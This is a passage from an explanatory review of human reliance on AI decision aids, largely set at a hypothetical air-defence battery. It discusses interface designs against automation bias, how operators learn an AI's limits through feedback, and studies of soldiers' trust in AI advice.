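Without the countdown, there were no significant differences between showing people the advice first and having them answer first. With the countdown, people who saw the advice first followed much more bad advice. Those who answered first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and scored about the same, on a scale that gives half credit for the second-best medicine. At those speeds, a person gets through about 29 puzzles in twenty minutes with the advice first and 22 when answering first, which would mean seven fewer patients treated if the aliens were real casualties.

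Fourteen seconds is about a third of the battery's forty seconds, and a real deadline is stricter than a number that turns red. An operator who spent 35 seconds on a first answer would have five left for the label. Swaroop and colleagues report that in experiments by Cao and colleagues, giving people less time to reconsider usually made them rely less on the advice. Rushing the second stage could therefore make people rely on the advice too little instead of too much. Answering first is easier to justify when the first look is quick, as in Rieger and Manzey's luggage screening, where a deadline of a few seconds did not lower the accuracy of people who saw the aid's advice second.

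Unlike most of the designs below, hiding the label doesn't depend on the AI's confidence figures. If those figures are wrong, the operator has still looked at the aircraft, although jamming that confuses the AI may also have spoiled the operator's radar picture.

### Fitting the help to the person and the case

An operator who seldom follows bad advice gains little from being slowed down. Swaroop and colleagues therefore tested whether a console could withhold advice until the operator answers, but only for the people and cases that need it. They studied people who had worked with the countdown and received, at random, no help, advice before answering, or advice after answering. They split these people into those who followed bad advice more often and those who followed it less.

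On hard puzzles, people who followed the advice more heavily scored 55% when it came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Lighter followers scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. The same was true of heavier followers on easy puzzles. Requiring only heavier followers to answer first, and only on hard cases, would keep the accuracy gain with the least delay.

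This pattern is promising, but Swaroop and colleagues found it by exploring data from a few dozen people, and they did not build a console that used the rule. Such a console would also have to identify the heavier followers. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who they were, but people who followed a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes mostly did so in the next ten. Because feedback at a battery is slow, the console would probably have to record how often people follow bad advice in simulated attacks.

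Hiding the AI's label from only some operators would hinder crews less than slowing everyone down, though an operator who worked out why the console kept hiding it might resent it more. Recognising hard cases is also a problem. Swaroop and colleagues suggest using the AI's own uncertainty, but this would fail if jamming led the AI to confidently label aircraft it could no longer identify.

### Replacing the score with a yes or no

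A console can show "62% hostile" or only whether the figure is above or below a threshold. Economists call this second approach coarsening. It gives people less information, but they may use it better.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested it on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists approved or refused real loan applications and earned a bonus for each decision that matched what the borrower later did. An AI had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Each specialist judged ten applications under each of the five conditions, with no time limit.

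| What the specialist saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

With the line at 50, specialists also took roughly 43 seconds per application, compared with 46 with the full score. They were still much less accurate than the AI, which would have been right 82% of the time by itself. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time.

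The yes-or-no display worked because specialists gave too much weight to their own impressions. Suppose a specialist has doubts about an applicant whose score is 58. She would refuse if she saw the score, but if she sees only "above 50", she cannot tell a 58 from a 95, so she treats the message as stronger evidence than a 58 and approves, which is more likely to be right. The message also makes a 95 look weaker than it is, but she would probably have approved that applicant anyway. This depends on putting the cutoff where the decision should change, and the cutoffs at 30 and 70 gave no improvement over the full score.

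Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best place for the line is roughly the AI score at which someone with no other information should switch from one decision to the other. For the battery, this is the firing threshold worked out earlier, *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*). That threshold depends on what the battery is protecting, so a manufacturer can't set the line at the factory.

Unlike the loan specialists, an operator who has just had a call from a civil airport has useful information that the AI lacks. To weigh the call against the AI's score, the operator needs to know whether that score was just above the threshold or close to 100%. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a three-level display, like a traffic light, on people who could look up evidence for themselves. Participants were right 72.5% of the time with this display and 72.3% with the full score,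 so the coarser display made no real difference in that study.

Crews have little reason to switch off a display that saves them time, but some will feel that it hides information from them. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered specialists a choice, 69 wanted the full score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no answer, and 35 wanted no AI.

The greater danger is that the confidence figures behind the cutoff become inaccurate. Marusich and colleagues warn that confidence displays need accurate confidence measures, that a machine's reliability can change fast in contested settings, and that people's trust tends to lag behind those changes. If jamming pushed all the AI's estimates upwards, a crew that could see the numbers might notice that every aircraft was suddenly above 90%. A crew with a yes-or-no display would see only more yeses, as it would in a real attack.

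### Prompts that give reasons for doubt

When the AI labels an aircraft hostile, the console could also display a question, such as "What would you expect to see if this were an airliner?", or a fact that counts against the label, such as "climbing along a civil air route". *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recommends both kinds of tool. It calls the first a reflection machine and the second a defeater, the philosophers' word for a reason to give up a belief. A defeater can suggest that the label is false, as the civil air route does, or that the label is unreliable whether or not it is true, as "radar jammed" would.

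The right interface design depends on why the operator accepts bad advice. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence against the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and defer to the machine anyway. They cite a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the other engine, and 75% of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. A line of text pointing to the engine instruments might prevent the error if a pilot had not looked at them, but a pilot who had looked and decided that the computer must know better would need a reason to doubt it.

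The proposal is a philosophical argument that Jovchevski and colleagues did not test on anyone. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related argument that existing forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision, and proposes that machines should help people weigh the evidence for and against each possibility. That seems right for a doctor who has an afternoon to decide, but an operator reading 240 words a minute would need 20 seconds to read 40 words on each side.

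People will stop reading a question that appears with every label, just as doctors with alert fatigue stop reading warnings when they see too many. If each prompt takes five seconds and the AI issues 100 labels in a night, a question on every label takes more than eight minutes in total. If the radar data conflict with the label in ten cases, a defeater (a prompt that gives a reason to doubt the label) shown only in those cases takes 50 seconds in total, and its appearance signals a conflict in the data.

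Unlike a confidence score, a warning about jamming becomes more useful as conditions differ more from those in which the developers tested the AI. But the information has to come from outside the AI, because software that has failed to detect a civil air route cannot display that route as a reason for doubt.

### Asking several AIs

A console might show labels from three AIs side by side, so that the operator would know to look harder when they disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *More Isn't Always Better*, with 348 people who predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, while participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. There was no deadline, and the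 sessions allowed about a minute per case.

In two of the three tasks, people's final answers were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one (73.7% versus 70.6% in the income task). Advice from five AIs did not improve accuracy further, and when the five split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's answers.

Agreement among the AIs was very persuasive. In the income task with three AIs, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one AI dissented from a wrong majority. However, a dissenting AI also reduced how often people adopted the majority's advice when it was right, from 90% to 46%.

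Deferring to a unanimous panel would have been sensible if the AIs' mistakes had been unrelated. By the same reasoning as for two advisers, three such AIs that all contradict a person who is right 64% of the time would be correct in about 88% of cases. A rough estimate from Tsuchiya and Baba's averages is that the unanimous panels were right in only about half of such disagreements. The AIs all learned from the same 500 examples, which probably explains why they made the same mistakes. Participants still switched to the panel's answer 84% of the time.

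An operator can read labels from three models in a second or two if they come without explanations, so crews would probably tolerate them. The labels are more likely to help if the models are independent, because three models that use the same radar may all be wrong when it is jammed.

### Directing the operator's eyes

None of these designs helps much with an error of omission. If the operator is studying aircraft four while aircraft five, which the machine has not labelled, turns towards the city, the operator has no advice to question. An eye tracker can record what the operator has looked at, and the console can highlight what they have missed.

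*Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* describes a system that records what a fighter pilot's gaze rests on and what it showed at that moment. When the pilot looks at the altimeter, for example, the system stores both the look and the altitude. It can then compare what the pilot last saw with what is true now. The designers want to draw attention to critical information without adding nuisance alerts.

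Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system for guiding attention during live air-combat manoeuvres. Participants monitored software that was apparently flying the aircraft while they carried out other combat tasks. With the attention system on, they performed better, trusted the software more and had a lower workload. This is the most realistic test described here. The time pressure came from the manoeuvres rather than from a fixed limit on each decision.

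Pilots might do better at their other tasks, feel less burdened and report more trust because they spend less time watching the software, so these results don't show that the pilots would have caught more of its errors. The results are good news if the software deserved the extra trust.

Pilots can take in a highlight at a glance, and they are unlikely to switch off something that lightens their work. But the system needs a rule for how often pilots should look at each thing. If designers base that rule on how reliable the autopilot was in testing, the highlights will draw pilots' eyes away from the autopilot when it starts to fail.

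### Letting the machine decide the easy cases

Operators have more time for hard cases if they never see the easy ones. Under selective automation, the machine handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with people judging whether factual statements were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the experimenters adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were actually true. Participants had no time limit, could search the web, and earned money for accuracy.

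In the first stage, people who saw a confident estimate did worse than the estimate would have done alone, because they overruled it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute nearly all of this to people's overconfidence in their own findings, and hardly any to distrust of the AI. People did better than the AI when it was unsure. For example, they were right 62% of the time when its estimate was 50%, which is no better than chance. The experimenters therefore tested a policy on new participants that let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

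| Who decided | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The mixed policy was the most accurate, and it cut the human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, averaged over all the statements. A variant that hid the estimate from people on the uncertain cases was almost as accurate, at 74.7%. Most of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, and very little from having both work on the same statement.

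The battery could use this at the harmless end of the scale. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft in a year, the AI left 815 unflagged, and only five of those were hostile. Ignoring all 815 would leave the operator 185 to examine. But nobody would examine the five hostile aircraft. Using the same policy at the other end of the scale would mean firing without human approval, which accuracy figures alone can't justify.

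Selective automation adds no friction for people to resent, but it suffers more than the other designs from misleading confidence. Nobody looks at the cases where the AI's confidence is high, so nobody notices when they start to go wrong. Agarwal and colleagues point out that designers can readjust an AI's estimates to follow slow changes. That does not address sudden changes, such as jamming that begins overnight.

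### Thirty seconds per case and a check that takes twenty

Under a gentler policy, a person stays in charge of every case but makes a careful check only when it is likely to be worth the time. Suppose the operator has 30 seconds per aircraft. Reading the label and acting on it takes five seconds, and pointing a camera at the aircraft takes 20, so there is time for only one check. The camera is right 90% of the time for both hostile and harmless aircraft. Suppose also that the operator loses 100 points for the less serious of the two mistakes and 5 points for the 20-second delay, because the aircraft gets closer.

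As before, *p* is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a miss. Without a check, the operator makes the better choice on the AI's figure alone and can expect to lose

the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *W*

With a check, the operator does what the camera indicates and can expect to lose

0.1 × *p* × *M* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × *W* + 5

If both mistakes cost 100, the second figure is always 15. The first is above 15 only when *p* is between 15% and 85%, so those are the aircraft to check. Other costs move the limits:

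| | Hold fire without a check | Check | Fire without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | Below 15% | 15–85% | Above 85% |
| Wrong shot three times as bad | Below 29% | 29–95% | Above 95% |
| Miss four times as bad | Below 4% | 4–65% | Above 65% |

The console can do this arithmetic and show the operator "hold", "check" or "fire". An aircraft at 55% needs a check in every row. One at 90% needs a check only if a wrong shot is the worse mistake. If two aircraft arrive together and there is time to check only one, the operator should check the one for which a check saves more. If both mistakes are equally bad, a check saves 35 points at 50% and 5 points at 80%. If the delay did more than 40 points of harm, perhaps because the aircraft was already over the suburbs, no check would be worth making in the first row.

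Crews might still come to resent the checks. At 80%, the camera confirms the label about three times out of four, and each confirmation takes two thirds of the available time. After several confirmations in a row, an operator may well start skipping checks, even though the rule is right on average.

The rule also depends on the AI's figures being accurate. Suppose jamming starts, and only 70% of the aircraft that the AI rates as 95% likely to be hostile really are. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the console still shows "fire" and the screen looks the same as before, but the operator can now expect to lose 30 points per aircraft by firing, instead of 15 by checking.

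One safeguard is to check a random one in ten of the AI's confident labels. If the AI's stated 95% confidence is accurate, the camera should contradict the label in about 14% of these checks. If the true figure is 70%, it should do so in about 34%. Over 30 checks, that is roughly ten contradictions instead of four, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. But 30 checks require 300 confident labels, and the attack may be over by then. A separate jamming detector would react much faster. When it goes off, the console could prompt the operator to check every aircraft that is far enough away to allow it, whatever the AI's confidence.

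## How do operators learn a system's limits, and why is that harder in war?

Besides revealing jamming, random camera checks at the battery would tell the crew within 20 seconds whether a label was right, which crews seldom find out. People learn how far to trust a machine by predicting whether it will be right, acting on the prediction, seeing the outcome and adjusting. An operator who accepts a "hostile" label for a drone, then sees on camera that it is carrying a parcel, trusts the next drone label a little less. An operator who never sees the outcome learns nothing from predicting and acting, however often they do it.

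### When experience makes people better

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein worked out when this kind of learning produces intuition worth trusting. They started with nearly opposite views of experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, often with good results.

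Kahneman and Klein agreed that sound intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". How confident someone feels is a poor guide to whether these conditions were met. The two cite an earlier review that found real expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among court judges and intelligence analysts.

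Some feedback is worse than none because it teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Settings where experience misleads people in this way are called "wicked" environments.

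Kahneman and Klein classify war, like poker, as an activity with real patterns and a great deal of chance. An operator at an air-defense battery has to learn both how hostile aircraft behave and when the AI misjudges them. Twenty years of watching radar teaches an operator a lot about aircraft but little about a recently installed AI program. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some parts of a job and not others, and they warn that people find it hard to tell where their own skill ends.

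### Fighter pilots and the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, shows how well trust can develop when the feedback is good. The system compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

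Engineers were working on the system by 1983. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air-safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots, even though the system could save their lives. Their resistance mattered because a pilot can switch the system off.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what had led them to trust the system. The most important reason was that it rarely interfered without cause. To achieve this, engineers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rate their anxiety. The engineers then set the system to act late enough that pilots would not find it a nuisance, but early enough for the aircraft to clear the ground. The test pilots also liked that the system's manoeuvre was the one they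 had learned in training, and that two arrows on the display moved together as the system got ready to act.

By Kahneman and Klein's standards, conditions are ideal for pilots to learn the limits of Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground. The ground doesn't move or hide, and a pilot knows at once if the aircraft has pulled up for no reason. After a rescue, there is video and usually a pilot who survived to describe it. One trainee, quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, remembered starting a mock fight and then waking as if in bed, with an instructor shouting at him to recover. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how an allied trainee, saved after blacking out, visited the squadron whose test pilots and engineers had worked on the system.

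The system entered service in late 2014. The ASASI slides listed four confirmed saves, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gave a total of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in December 2026, a figure from the manufacturer. That is roughly one aircraft a year in a fleet of more than 600, so most pilots will never need the system. They learn about it from other pilots' rescues and from their own flights, in which it does not intervene. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, asked F-16 pilots about stories and reputation as well as their own experience, and found that most received the system well in its first year.

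Air forces now ask for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported the Navy's plans in September 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reported that Taiwan's air force pressed for earlier delivery after losing an aircraft in January 2026. The missing pilot had reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude, so it is unclear whether Auto-GCAS would have saved him.

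But pilots who accept the system may still trust it too much. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which leaves about one in fifty. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect it to save them every time will fly more recklessly, perhaps using the two arrows to judge how low they can go. Pilots who do this also get prompt feedback, but a crash could be the first clear sign that they trusted the system too much.

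### Sepsis alerts and the patients who recover

People can also learn to recognize patterns in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot infected babies before blood tests came back positive. Researchers identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature, and built a training course around them.

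Many hospitals now use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis, with widely varying results. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used alert made by the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The software would have raised an alert in 18% of stays, but only 12% of those alerts were right, and it missed 67% of the sepsis cases. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right about seven times in eight, so doctors would have learned from experience to ignore it.

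A system developed at Johns Hopkins did much better. Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that it caught 82% of sepsis cases at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. In a companion study, Adams and colleagues found that patients with sepsis died in hospital less often when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than that of patients whose alerts were confirmed later or not at all. The study was not randomized, so some of the difference may come from staffing or from how obvious each case was.

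Doctors get less informative feedback than pilots do, because treatment can hide whether an alert was right. Suppose a sepsis alert is right 12% of the time, and doctors give antibiotics to 100 patients it flags. If 97 of them go home well, the alert could seem to have saved 97 lives, though 88 of the 100 never had sepsis. Later tests settle some cases, but the doctor who answered the alert may be off shift by then. A hospital can fix much of this by sending each doctor the final diagnoses.

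### Strikes that nobody investigates

After an air strike, the crew may see that a building has collapsed, but not who was inside. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq for *The New York Times Magazine* and reported in 2017 that one in five of the coalition strikes they had identified killed civilians. The coalition's figure was about one in 157. Both figures have weaknesses, since the reporters covered only some areas and the coalition rarely sent anyone to the site. But a targeting team that knew only the coalition's figure would have known of almost no errors to learn from.

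The way a military classifies the dead can make its record misleading as well as incomplete. In 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in *The New York Times* that the US government, when tallying drone strike casualties, counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The strike itself therefore produced the evidence that it was justified. If an AI recommended targets under that rule and half of the men it picked were civilians, its record could still look nearly perfect. Training the next version on that record would pass on the mistake.

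The air-defence battery falls between the fighter and the strike cell in how much its operator learns from each decision. If the operator holds fire, they soon find out what the aircraft is, because it either lands or attacks. If they shoot it down over the city, they can identify it from the wreckage, but wreckage that sinks at sea may never be identified. A crew that always fires on a "hostile" label may therefore learn least about the AI's false alarms.

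### How far trust should fall after an error

Suppose the operator does learn that the AI has just mislabelled a ballistic missile. The AI normally labels 95% of missiles correctly, so the mistake could be one of the expected 5%. Someone could also be jamming the radar, in which case the AI might label only, say, half of missiles correctly. A wrong label is therefore ten times as likely under jamming. If the operator had put the chance of jamming at 5%, one wrong label should raise that estimate to 34% and a second to 84%.

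Each correct label is only weak evidence against jamming, because correct labels are about half as likely with jamming as without it (50% against 95%). It takes four correct labels to offset one wrong one. Justified trust in a good system should therefore fall quickly and recover slowly, unless the crew finds out what went wrong. If a technician confirms that the jamming has stopped, for example, trust can recover at once. For small drones, which the AI mislabels 45% of the time even without jamming, one more mistake is almost no evidence of jamming.

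Lee and See's review describes trust declining over time after faults and then recovering gradually. Trust can recover even if the fault continues, once operators understand the fault and can work around it. This makes sense because a predictable fault is easier to manage than one that could happen at any time. According to research by De Visser, Pak and Shaw, summarised in *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, trust does not return the way it was first won, and may need an explanation or an apology. Operators can act on an explanation of the cause, but an apology alone doesn't make the system's next label more likely to be right.

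In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that the same review describes, people's trust in an AI fell after it made errors, but their reliance on it fell less. The review attributes this partly to people blaming the errors on a temporary outside cause. This was the only one of the review's six studies that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so researchers know far more about how people come to trust an AI than about how they adjust afterwards.

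### One faulty drone among four

In 2009, Keller and Rice found that when one automated aid made mistakes, people also trusted the reliable aids beside it less, according to slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association. Researchers call this contagion or the pull-down effect. It would be a serious problem for a fighter pilot supervising four drones, because one faulty drone could lead the pilot to stop using the three good ones.

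*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports a test of this by a team including Joseph Lyons, who also led the Auto-GCAS interviews. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic simulator. In each mission, they watched four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone.

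The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, though it did increase their workload. Giving the drones different names and suggested abilities made no difference. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and Lyons called for replication. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fighter pilots will behave like volunteers in laboratory studies.

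Whether one drone's failure should lower a pilot's trust in the other three depends on why it failed. If a bird damaged its camera, the pilot has no reason to doubt the others. If all four use software that mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers, the pilot should doubt all of them around fuel lorries, including those that have made no mistakes. Pilots who judge each drone only by its own record would miss this shared fault, so they need to know which parts the drones have in common.

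### Why a very reliable machine's errors get through

The better a machine is, the fewer mistakes people see and the less practice they get at spotting them. If the battery's AI were wrong 1% of the time, an operator who found out whether 50 of its labels were correct would have a 61% chance of seeing no errors. The operator would need to see about 300 correct labels in a row to be 95% sure that the error rate was below 1%.

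People are also more likely to overlook things that are rare. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An operator looking for an AI's occasional mistake has a similar task, although the participants were not checking a machine's advice.

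Even an operator who notices something wrong has good reason to defer to the AI. By the earlier formula for disagreements, an AI that is right 99% of the time will be right in 92% of its disagreements with an operator who is right 90% of the time. Deferring is therefore sensible in general, but it means that the operator will usually dismiss their own doubts even when those doubts are correct.

A more reliable AI can still be the better choice. Suppose one AI is wrong 10% of the time and another 1%. Crews catch seven in ten of the first AI's errors because they are used to its mistakes, but only two in ten of the second's. Of 1,000 labels, 30 errors get past the crew with the first AI and 8 with the second. Now suppose jamming raises the second AI's error rate to 10% and the crew still catches only two in ten. Then 80 errors get through, compared with 30 for the first AI.

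### What war adds

An enemy can cause that change on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers from DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent six days training an AI to detect approaching people, using a group of Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The AI detected none of them, though a human guard would probably have noticed a moving box.

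An average error rate is a reliable guide only if tomorrow's cases resemble yesterday's. An enemy who finds out about the cardboard box will use it every time. The enemy can also spend several weeks sending drones that the AI recognises easily, so that the crew learns to rely on it, and then send a different kind. The enemy is then deliberately creating the kind of wicked environment that, in Kahneman and Klein's account, arises by accident.

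Conditions can drift away from the test data even without an enemy. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off its sepsis alert in April 2020, because patients during the Covid-19 pandemic were so different that it raised too many false alarms. Staff could see the problem because they received the extra alerts all day, but a rise in missed cases would have been much harder to notice. One of Kahneman and Klein's requirements for using an algorithm is that conditions are unlikely to change, and few wars would meet it.

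The events that matter most may be ones the crew has never seen. An operator at a quiet post might watch 900 harmless aircraft in a year and no hostile ones. The operator can then learn how often the system raises false alarms, but not how often it misses attacks. The first attack may also come when the crew is exhausted.

Fatigue does not affect trust as one might expect. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 US Army drone operators, most of whom arrived after a working day of more than 12 hours. In an hour-long mission in the Army's own simulator, they searched for an important target while an aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, which they had to confirm or reject. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators, with 10% false alarms, and 70% accurate for the others, with 30% false alarms.

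Two standard trust questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues, showed no difference between the groups. But operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. One mission may be too short for operators to tell the two aids apart. If it contained ten alerts, the better aid would produce two or more false ones 26% of the time, and the worse aid would produce at most one 15% of the time.

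The gap in trust between the two aid groups was widest among the most tired operators, at 5.02 points, compared with 1.38 among those in the middle and 0.41 among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people resent the effort of watching an unreliable aid and stop using it. That would contradict the common view that fatigue makes people rely more on machines, though they cite two other experiments with similar results. But the study recruited fewer than the planned 34 people, and splitting 22 people by aid and tiredness leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so the pattern needs to be tested in a larger sample.

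Rank can stop a crew from using what its members have learned. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part, and found that in 31 of them crew members failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's mistake. A junior operator who has noticed that the AI confuses gliders with drones may also hesitate to contradict a commander who wants to fire. If nobody records the problem, the next shift has to discover it again.

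Frequent software updates can also make a crew's experience out of date. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the person and AI together less accurate, if the AI starts making mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust it. Suppose a new version of the battery's software raises its accuracy on drones from 55% to 70% but lowers its accuracy on missiles from 95% to 85%. Crews used to following it on missiles would let three times as many errors through. In a war, engineers may have to release updates every few weeks to keep up with the enemy's tactics, faster than most crews can collect enough confirmed outcomes to learn where each version makes mistakes.

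### Teaching the limits before deployment

Because crews learn a system's limits poorly in war, they need to learn as much as possible beforehand. Experience with Auto-GCAS suggests involving them while engineers can still change the design. Its pilots' own judgement of when to pull up determined when the system would act. A survey of 142 F-16 pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, found that how easy they thought the system was to use was only moderately related to how useful they thought it was. Asking operators only about the screen would therefore miss much of what they care about.

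Operators don't always accept a system with a good record. Wilson and colleagues mention Army operators who land the Shadow drone by hand, using a complicated checklist, even though its automatic landing is highly reliable. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, a US Navy tactics instructor says that naval pilots will have to fly with drone wingmen before they can trust them as they trust human ones. Those flights could also give the pilots reasons to distrust the drones.

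Tests with operators should reproduce the real workload. A crew that catches nine in ten of the AI's mistakes with one aircraft on the screen may catch only three in ten when there are six aircraft, the radio is busy and the crew is ten hours into its shift. Like the experiments on time pressure, these tests also need answers from operators working without the AI, for comparison, and many cases that the AI has labelled wrongly.

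Developers can then publish the error rates for each set of conditions, along with the number of tests behind them. For the battery, such a table might look like this:

| Conditions | Ballistic missiles labelled correctly | Small drones labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% of 400 | 60% of 200 |
| Rain | 95% of 100 | 45% of 100 |
| Jamming | 80% of 40 | Not tested |

The overall figure for drones in clear weather and rain is the same 55% as before, which would have hidden the difference between the two conditions. With only forty tests, the true rate for missiles under jamming could easily be anywhere from 65% to 90%. "Not tested" may be the most useful entry, because the crew learns from it that nobody knows how the AI will perform. Publishing the table widely would also help the enemy, so it would probably have to stay within the forces that use the system. Each software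 update would require a new table.

Training can expose operators to failures they don't see in normal use. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had some participants experience an aid's failures during training, while others only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures were less complacent and later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but this did not reliably stop them from following wrong advice.

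Trainers have to plant AI failures in drills, since 50 drills with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time would probably include none. If they plant one in every third drill, they must also tell crews the real rate, or crews will reject too much good advice. A simulator can show the right answer seconds after each decision, which gives crews the fast, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires. But crews can only rehearse failures that somebody has thought of. A separate team playing the enemy, free to try odd tactics such as hiding in cardboard boxes, would add some that the designers did not foresee.

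Klein's "premortem" is another simple way to find such failures. Before carrying out a plan, team members imagine that it has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down the reasons, and then read them out in turn, starting with the leader. A crew could do this before a shift, and because everyone has to give a reason for failure, a junior operator can mention the gliders without seeming to contradict anyone. Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about the use of AI in decisions to go to war, similarly recommends educating decision-makers about AI, assigning some people to challenge assumptions, and keeping audit trails. Heng has not tested these proposals. An audit trail would help a crew learn only if someone later adds what each target turned out to be and tells the people who made the decision.

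## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Trainers who plant AI failures in drills need to know whether their crews tend to accept too much AI advice or too little. Crews that accept too much need practice at catching wrong labels, but more planted failures might make the problem worse for crews that already reject good advice. Lawyers and ethicists who write about AI in targeting often assume that soldiers will approve whatever the machine recommends. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they frequently have no evidence for this. Several teams have studied soldiers, cadets and officers directly. None found broad deference to AI, and some report the opposite, but most of their experiments can't show whether the soldiers were right to accept or refuse the advice.

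### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The best evidence comes from a task similar to the one at the battery. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. The pictures hid part of each aircraft, and in the harder rounds hid one of the three features completely.

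In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The screen described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

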